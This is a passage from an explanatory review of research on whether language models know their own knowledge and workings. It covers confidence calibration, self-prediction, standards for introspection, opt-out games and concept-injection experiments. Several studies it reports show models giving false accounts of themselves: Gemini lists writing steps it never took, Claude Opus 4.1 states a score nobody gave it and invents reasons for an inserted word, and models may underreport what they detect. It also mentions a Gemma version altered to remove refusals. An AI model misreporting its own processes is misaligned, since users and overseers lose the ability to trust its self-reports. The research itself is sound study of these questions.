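The two figures come from different methods. The first uses percentages that the models wrote, and the second uses a probe that reads a number from the models' internal activity. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so Yax and colleagues could not use one for comparison. Some of the rise may come from replacing written percentages with a probe, since probes often find information that is missing from models' replies. The training also adjusted the network, and the adjusted version could no longer answer questions, so it is closer to a specialised judge built from the model than to a model that has learned to tell users when it is unsure.

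To find out what the estimates were based on, the researchers compared them with output consistency, which they calculated from the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, whether the favoured option is right (an accuracy of 0.97) or wrong (an accuracy of 0.01).

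On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. Its confidence was high when it reliably chose the right option, but also on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never estimated its accuracy at less than 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Although its confidence followed its consistency, it still correlated fairly well with its accuracy overall, because a model that knows a subject well is usually right when it is consistent.

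In arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence followed accuracy (a correlation of 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic questions differed from the training questions mainly in difficulty, whereas ophthalmology and philosophy were new subjects. On science and medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' confidence followed consistency instead. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training material in meaning, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

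The models therefore seem to have learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question and how to read the concentration of their own answers, which they learned earlier in training. Only the second ability carried over to new subjects.

When the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network, confidence on science and medicine followed consistency as closely as before. The link is therefore not a by-product of the probe's original position at the end of the network, where the probabilities of the options are about to emerge and the probe could simply have copied consistency. With the probe halfway through, the average correlation with accuracy dropped to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

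Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access only to what it has absorbed, not to the truth, and that it can absorb a falsehood as firmly as a fact. If so, none of these methods will reliably expose a misconception on an unfamiliar subject. A model that assigns 97% confidence to a wrong answer will still give it when an error loses nine points, and training in faithfulness will make it report that 97%. Correcting its confidence requires outside evidence, such as a reliable reference or marked answers to similar questions. The hospital in the earlier example would need to train its model's self-assessment on questions from its own records, because training on general medical questions might leave confident errors about those records unnoticed.

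Larger models and models that reason before answering may do better. Written reasoning can reveal that a familiar answer conflicts with something else the model has learned, but the experiment prevented this by having the models answer immediately.

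## Do models know themselves, or only which questions are hard?

The models Yax and colleagues studied judged unfamiliar questions mainly by how consistent their own answers were. A model's consistency is a fact about that model, but if the same questions also make other models answer inconsistently, it mostly reflects how hard the questions are. A model could then predict its failures well without knowing anything specific to itself.

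Suppose every leading model gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right and the same 20 wrong. Each model also gets five of the other ten right, but which five varies by model. A model that can judge only how hard questions are for models in general could assign 90% confidence to the 70, 10% to the 20 and 50% to the ten. Its AUROC would be 0.99, which is almost perfect. Yet on the ten questions where self-knowledge could help, its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Evidence of self-knowledge therefore has to come from cases where models differ.

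In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues looked for evidence of self-knowledge in two models, A and B, that had learned from different text. They trained each model to predict both its own success on trivia questions and the other's. When predicting A's results, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. When predicting B's results, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out any difference in general skill and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting itself.

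### Predicting one's own behaviour

Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model, so some researchers test whether a model can predict its own output, right or wrong. *Looking Inward* used questions such as what the second character of the model's response would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

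The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that both had similar evidence. They then tested both on kinds of question left out of the training.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
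| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so the result can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the network begins to compute the answer it would give and then extracts the property it was asked to predict, which would explain why the predictions followed the change in behaviour.

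It would also explain where self-prediction failed. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response, all of which depend on far more text than a network can work out before it produces its first token. The advantage also disappeared when models had to predict whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

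### A model's nearest relatives

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) proposed a simpler explanation for the advantage. Similar models should be good at predicting each other, and the model most similar to Llama is Llama itself. A fair comparison therefore needs a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design that began its training from different random numbers.

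Researchers tested 21 open models, including some that were nearly identical, on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model could consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a nearly identical model's.

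The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its replies correlated about as well with the probabilities of near twins. The models did well on grammar whether measured by replies or by probabilities, so they had understood the questions. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result. It included random strings of words, which have no correct continuation that could lead all the models to the same answer.

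These findings conflict less with *Looking Inward* than they seem to. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did poorly before such training, scoring about as well as if they had always guessed the most common response. Training may create an ability that models otherwise lack. But *Looking Inward* did not include near twins, so similarity could explain some or all of its effect. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to the concepts each network has learned. Lindsey does not think this advantage shows that models are aware of their own processing.

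Newer studies have not settled the matter. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that on average models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it, even without training or written reasoning. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and a decision in an ethical dilemma. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help to predict what it will do more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Naphade and colleagues did not account for similarity between models, so Song and colleagues' objection also applies to their result.

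In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), training improved self-prediction in three families of open models, but comparisons between models did not consistently show that the improvement came from access to their own workings. Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model, gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions, reasoning that "max" was the usual choice. Only one of its five solutions called a function on the list. Opus 4.7 had described what programmers commonly do, which differed from what it did in most of its own solutions.

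In another example, adding a short misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the addition would make no difference.

### Explaining self-reports without self-knowledge

Some experiments ask models about their internal activity instead of their behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined three of these to see whether a model could succeed using only the text it was given.

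In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her. The researchers sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's internal activity, showed the model some labeled examples, and had it label new ones. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence of introspection. But the groups largely matched whether the action was morally wrong, which a model can judge from the description alone.

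Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before using them to choose which pattern of activity would define the groups. The new groups still depended on the model's internal activity, but no longer on anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group. In a version of the task without moral labels, a simple classifier did at least as well as the model, even though it saw only the numbers representing the input words before any layer had processed them.

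In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models could report how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The table compares the models' accuracy in sorting such cases into three groups with that of a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

| Belief to report | Model | Classifier given two names |
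|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, original fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

The names alone contain enough information to succeed on this task, so success does not require access to a belief. However, the comparison does not show how the models reached their answers, because the classifier learned from several hundred examples and the models saw 30.

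In the last experiment, Lindsey inserted a concept into the internal activity of Claude models by adding a steering vector, and the models sometimes detected it. The prompt offered no clue, but a model might have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that did not alter the internal activity and instead used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with X."

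Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely reported an insertion on normal trials and detected some real insertions. But they also reported insertions when only the prompt was unusual. Even when they had a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, they could not tell one from an insertion. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they could not test the original Claude models. A model that replies "I'm not sure" may likewise be reacting to an odd question rather than to a gap in its knowledge.

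### Predicting one's own errors

Comparing models can also test whether a model knows its own errors. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from exam questions alone whether each of the two would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because Llama gets about 78% of such questions right. Predicting success every time would have scored about the same, so a small advantage for Llama could easily have gone unnoticed.

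Their other results are more informative. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct ones. A predictor trained on the past results of eight models was also 2.2 percentage points more accurate, on average, than predictors trained on one model each. This implies that different models' failures have a good deal in common.

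Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that this overlap can hide real self-knowledge. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe reading Gemma's internal activity can therefore predict Llama's success fairly well just by detecting whether Gemma will succeed. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained probes on all the questions but compared them only on those where exactly one of the two models was right.

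The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a probe reading the model's own activity than for the best probe reading another model's. All probes read activity at the end of the question, before any answer.

| Model whose success was predicted | All trivia questions | Trivia where the models differed | Maths where the models differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
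| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

On trivia, an advantage appeared for all four models once shared successes and failures were removed. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it comes from retrieving facts that a particular model has stored. There was no advantage in maths, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a model has memorised.

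The comparison puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If a probe on Gemma's activity relies on signs that Gemma will succeed, it will make wrong predictions about Llama on the questions where the two models differ. But this could happen only if Gemma's activity contained information about Gemma's own success, so the trivia result would still be evidence of something specific to each model. The effect is small, though, and finding it with a probe doesn't show that the models use this information when they state their confidence.

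### When one model is confident and another is not

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested the stated confidence of 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six question sets covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model stated, yes or no, whether it could answer it.

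Moran and Whiting's main measure, pairwise calibration, compares two models on the same questions. It tests whether model A does better than model B on questions where A is confident of answering correctly and B is not. If there are 100 such questions, and A alone is right on 30 of them and B alone on 10, the difference in confidence helps predict which model will succeed. If each alone is right on 20, it doesn't. They summarise this with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is 1 when differences in confidence and in success always go together and 0 when they are unrelated.

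A question's general difficulty cannot explain a difference between two models' answers to it, so this measure comes closer to measuring self-knowledge than ordinary calibration does. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for MATH, a set of somewhat easier competition problems.

Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge if one model is much weaker. If B says no to everything and gets everything wrong, any difference between the two models depends only on A. The pair will then have a high score if A says yes to easy questions and no to hard ones, which A can do without knowing anything that sets it apart from other models. Moran and Whiting therefore compared models of similar accuracy, and the link disappeared on every set of questions except MATH.

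They also calculated how strong the link would be if each model's confidence matched its own results as well as it actually does, but different questions were hard for each model. For general knowledge, this figure was far higher than the real one, so almost all the useful information in the models' confidence was about difficulties they shared. On factual questions, the models seemed to rank difficulty on the same scale and to differ mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

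That scale was not especially accurate either. For general knowledge, questions' positions on the shared confidence scale had a correlation of 0.59 with their positions on a similar scale of actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed. For olympiad mathematics, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08.

### The crowd and the individual

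A single yes or no might be too noisy to show what a model knows about itself, so Moran and Whiting chose one or two typical models for each set of questions, asked each the same thing 20 times and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. They compared this with the consensus, the share of all models that said yes when asked once. They also trained a simple program to predict success from features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as length and number of hedging words. The table gives the AUROC for each.

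| Questions and model | Model's own repeated judgement | Consensus of all models | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
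| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The consensus predicted a model's results better than the model's own repeated judgement in six of the seven cases, and about equally well in the other. Someone deciding whether to trust Claude 3 Haiku's answer would have found it more useful to poll other models than to ask Haiku 20 times.

Haiku may still have some self-knowledge. Averaging many models' judgements cancels out their individual mistakes about difficulty, so the consensus could be more accurate even if each model knew a little about itself. A more direct test would predict a model's success from the other models' judgements, then check whether adding its own improves the prediction. The program's results also need careful interpretation, because it learned from answers marked right or wrong. Still, its lead on law suggests that the model's reasoning contained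 signs of trouble that its final yes-or-no answer did not reflect.

Moran and Whiting acknowledge several other limits. In the main comparison, each model gave only one yes or no per question, so a model that was 60% sure and one that was 95% sure could both say yes. Such coarse replies could easily hide the small model-specific signal that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions.

Moran and Whiting also removed the encyclopedia passages that normally come with the general-knowledge questions, and some questions may be ambiguous without them. A language model rewrote the programming tasks because many of the originals were unclear. If a question is unanswerable as written, a model's yes or no is weak evidence of its abilities. Moran and Whiting's analysis of shared scales relies on statistical assumptions that did not hold for mathematics and programming, so its results there are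 only exploratory.

### Solving the problem first

On MATH, differences in confidence between two models predicted which would do better, even when the two were equally accurate overall. The link was concentrated in pairs where only one model had been trained in reasoning, with a median of 0.129, and was not statistically significant when both or neither had. This fell short of what Moran and Whiting had hoped to find, which was that training in reasoning gives models a sense of which techniques they can carry out.

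The replies suggested that this happened because the reasoning models, when asked only whether they could solve a problem, often solved it and based their answer on how the attempt went. Moran and Whiting detected these attempts using rules based on signs such as numbered steps, mathematical notation and phrases that announce a solution. The rules are rough, and some models' training is not fully public, so the division into groups is approximate.

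The lack of a link between two reasoning models is still puzzling. If each had tried the problem, its confidence should have reflected its own chances, and differences in confidence should have helped predict which model would succeed. Perhaps both answered yes so often that their confidence rarely differed, or perhaps they were as confident in wrong solutions as in right ones.

Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge as judging one's capabilities without using them, so they do not count cases where a model solves a problem first and then judges whether it can. Other definitions are less strict. Singh and colleagues describe a philosophical view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, rather than by inspecting their minds. By analogy, a model could try to solve an equation to find out whether it can.

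If self-knowledge only has to be accurate and based on facts about the particular model, an estimate that a model bases on its own failed attempt counts, because another model might have succeeded. But the model can make this estimate only after trying the problem, so it is of little use to a company choosing which model should receive the problem.

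## What tests should a claim of self-knowledge pass?

When a model tries a problem, fails and then reports that it can't solve it, its report about itself is true. Researchers disagree about whether a true report is enough to count as self-knowledge. Much of the disagreement is about introspection, which in people means learning about one's own mental states from the inside instead of from outside evidence.

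### Standards for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lenient standard under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The process need not be direct. They note that, on some philosophical accounts, people infer their own states of mind much as they infer other people's.

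One of their examples fails this standard. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. It was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work.

Their other example, which concerns a setting called temperature, passes. At a low temperature, the software that picks each token nearly always picks the most likely one. At a high temperature, it picks unlikely tokens more often. The model has no direct access to the setting. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering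 scents" and answered "HIGH". The example passes because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer, so the report was caused by the setting it describes.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this standard is too permissive. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading she relies on, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

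Song and colleagues' stricter standard requires privileged access, meaning that introspection must give a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behaviour. Song and colleagues don't require perfect access. Their concern is that a model's report about itself is of little use if another program could learn as much by reading the same text.

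Gemini's temperature report fails the stricter standard because another model could read the sentence and draw the same conclusion. Song and colleagues tested temperature reports from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always judged its temperature to be high when prompted for a "crazy" sentence and low when prompted for a factual one. The models judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than other models could. Most such reports would therefore be unlikely to meet even the light standard, which also requires accuracy.

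Lindsey's four criteria for a model's report about its internal state include accuracy, grounding and internal influence. A report is grounded if it would change if the internal state were different. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to use that word is accurate but not grounded. Influence is internal if the state affects the report without passing through text the model has already produced. Gemini's report of its sampling temperature fails this test because the model relied on the sentence it had just written.

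Lindsey's remaining criterion is that the model must represent that it is in the state, not just express the state in words. Suppose researchers stimulate the part of a model that makes it write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may reply "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely word. That reply is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model had not recognised its state before it wrote the word.

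Singh and colleagues make a similar demand and argue that privileged access cannot replace it. Every computation in a language model uses internal activity, including sorting film reviews into positive and negative, which nobody calls introspection. They describe a simple alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity exceeds a certain size. The alarm would be accurate and respond to the network's real state, but it would not need to monitor that state in any richer sense. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish such an alarm from real self-monitoring, so they also want evidence about how the network is organised.

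These standards also lead to different conclusions about knowledge of facts. Suppose a model answers the question about Adam Kalai's birthday three times, notices that the dates differ and concludes that it doesn't know. Comșa and Shanahan would count this as introspection, and they suggest a method of this kind for reporting uncertainty. Song and colleagues would not, because an outsider could collect the same three answers just as easily. Lindsey would not either, because the model is reading its own output. The warning is equally useful to the user whichever standard is applied. Privileged access becomes valuable when an outsider can't easily get the same information.

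How often models have such access is still disputed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Letting the model opt out

Language models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own doubts, so a convincing report of uncertainty is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Animals can't describe their uncertainty, so researchers give them memory or perception tasks of varying difficulty and let them decline some. An animal that declines mostly the tasks it would have failed may be using a sense of its own uncertainty, but it may also have learned to avoid the kinds of task that earned it no reward. Singh and colleagues recall that sceptics proposed explanations for such results that didn't involve self-monitoring,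 and that progress eventually required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the idea in two games for language models. Before the Delegate Game, each model took a test to establish which questions it could answer. The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. In the game, the model first saw 50 other questions, its own answers to them, and which questions a simulated teammate had answered correctly. It then chose whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined number of correct answers.

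A model could play fairly well by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as subject, length, answer type and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these adjustments, Ackerman compared each model's decisions with whether it had originally got the question right. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded about 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets. The correlation was stronger, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model, when Ackerman replaced correctness with how widely the model had originally spread its probability over the options. Newer models generally did better, although two of the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did not do especially well.

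If a model plays well, the team should get more questions right than either player would alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science and 8.6 on short-answer facts. Some models had strong habits that hurt their play. GPT-5 was very reluctant to pass, while Grok 3 passed questions to a teammate who had got only five of 50 right. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they answered those more accurately than average. When Opus 4.1 was free to explain its choices, it gave its own earlier score as 22%, 64% or 36%, although nobody had told it the score.

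In a poster on the same work, Ackerman (2026) concedes that the controls can't remove every visible sign of difficulty. Post-training may also have taught models which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. The controls don't include other models' results, so a model could succeed by recognising what is hard for language models in general. The multiple-choice version has an even simpler explanation, which is that a model with no strong preference among the four answers may choose the option to pass by default, without anything in the network representing doubt.

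Having a teammate in the Delegate Game seems to help. In a version without one, models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass. Their choices followed the general difficulty of the questions more closely than they did with a teammate.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed models a question they had already answered, hid their earlier answer, told them it was wrong and asked for another. A model that can anticipate its answer could choose a different one, just as a person retaking a test they no longer remember could notice which answer comes to mind and avoid it if told they had got that question wrong.

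Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. In a neutral version, Ackerman therefore told them that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. The score is

lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) ÷ (100% − change rate in the neutral version)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its lift is 30/80, or about 0.38. A model that anticipated perfectly would score 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

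A model could also change its answer without anticipating the original one, by picking at random, choosing something implausible or becoming more erratic. Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, compares the new answers with the original probabilities. When GPT-4o changed an answer, it moved to its original second choice 73% of the time on facts and 44% on science, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the other three options. Its probabilities also became more concentrated, which counts against erratic choice.

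In the final analysis, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of questions that none of these alternatives could explain. But all the models Ackerman could check were more likely to change answers they had been unsure about, which fits poorly with the idea that they were anticipating their answers. If they were, the answers they were sure of should have been the easiest to avoid.

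### Planting a concept

Opt-out games show what a model does but not which internal state caused it. In concept injection, researchers create the internal state themselves, so they know what an accurate report would be.

Lindsey recorded the activity of Claude models when a prompt asked about a particular word, such as "dust" or "poetry", and subtracted their average activity for other words to get a steering vector for each of 50 concepts. Another prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to report an injection and then name the concept. If it wrote the word first, it could have noticed the concept by reading its own response.

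Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the response. In one failure, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To check whether injection made the model more inclined to answer yes to anything, Lindsey repeated the injections with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because that gave it an opening to mention the concept, but it still detected 18% of injections when the prompt let it talk about any concept after answering no.

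Another experiment tested whether models use their internal states without being asked about them. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with its earlier activity.

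Other researchers have since repeated the main experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared versions of Gemma 3 27B, including one modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. The detection rates below come from different settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

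| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (concept also named) | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 54% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained only | about 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen-32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | not given here |
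| Qwen-32B, with the document | 40% | 0.6 points higher |

The pretrained version of Gemma reported injections about equally often whether or not there was one, so its 40% is not evidence that it detected them. Another open model, OLMo, gained the ability to tell the difference during a stage of post-training that contrasts preferred responses with rejected ones. The other Gemma results and those from Qwen-32B suggest that models can detect more than they report. They may underreport partly because post-training teaches them to deny having thoughts.

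*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traced how the chat version of Gemma detects an injection. Some features produce the answer "No" by default, and others respond to the injection by suppressing those features. This resembles the way Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people unless it recognises the name.

Detecting that a concept was injected is easier than identifying the concept. The models Lederman and Mahowald tested named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong one, it chose "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the real concept was. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

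In their controls, injections at one setting led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so a tendency to make odd reports does not explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. Singh and colleagues also found that models mistake strange prompts for injections, which suggests that the models detect irregularity in general.

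In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. The fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B got 90% right, but a simple probe got 99%. Early in training, the probe was already right 98% of the time while the model was at chance. The probe also beat chance on networks with random, untrained weights. The disturbance therefore leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model could learn to report it without a broader ability to inspect itself. The model's score also depended heavily on where the researchers made the change, falling to 38% when they made it a few layers later.

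*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies Lindsey's four criteria to a similar task. It reports evidence against a direct link from the disturbance to the answer but acknowledges that detecting an anomaly may be the first step.

An injected concept is also an artificial state, unlike any that arises in ordinary use. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied preferences that a model had learned through training. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as noise and price, so common sense could not reveal them. The training data included neither the weights nor requests to report them.

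The model learned to make the intended choices before it learned to describe them accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported accurately and one that didn't, and compared which internal components mattered for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same internal information as the choices. A similar comparison could test whether a model's stated confidence shares a cause with its decision to answer.

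### Seven tests

An accurate self-assessment can have several causes. Zeng and colleagues note that their benchmark does not distinguish internal access from cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave. No single source lists all the tests below, which are drawn from the standards and experiments in this section and earlier ones. Each test rules out a different rival explanation.

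| Test | Rival explanation it excludes | Has any model passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Lucky guessing | Yes, many |
| Better than a predictor that sees only the question | Visible signs of difficulty | Some, by modest margins |
| Better than other models' consensus | Difficulty that models share | No clear case |
| Works without attempting the task | Trying first, then judging the attempt | On short questions, but weakly on long tasks |
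| Holds on new subjects | Having learned which familiar subjects go badly | Only in part |
| Guides costly choices | Expressions of doubt that affect nothing | Some, inefficiently |
| Changes when researchers change the internal state | A description memorised in training | Yes, several |

Doing better than chance is the easiest test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable without any self-knowledge, just by lowering its confidence on questions that look hard. The Delegate Game and Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on declining to answer both suggest that some models do more than react to how hard a question looks.

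Beating the consensus is much harder, and no model's own judgement clearly did so in Moran and Whiting's comparison. The models in *Looking Inward* predicted their own behaviour, not whether their answers would be correct, so that paper is not a counterexample.

Some uses require a model to judge whether it can do a task before trying it, but a user who only wants a warning about a finished answer loses nothing if the model tries first. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) passes the test of judging in advance on trivia, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents did little better than chance at predicting their success on long software repairs.

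Another weakness is that, on new subjects, the confidence of the models Yax and colleagues trained mostly followed how consistent their answers were rather than how accurate they were. The failure is only partial, because consistency is still a fact about the particular model.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 has the best record on choices with consequences among the models in these experiments, because it did well in both the Delegate Game and Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. But it earned more in the contracts only by becoming more cautious, so a good test has to check which tasks a model declines as well as how much it earns. Kumaran and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold below which models should decline, and found that the models used their confidence to apply it.

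Changing a model's internal state can show that a report depends on that state, but not that the report is correct. Gemma 3 27B passes this test because altering its internal activity changed both its stated confidence and how often it declined to answer. The same change can also make it more confident in a wrong answer, so this test has to be used alongside tests of accuracy.

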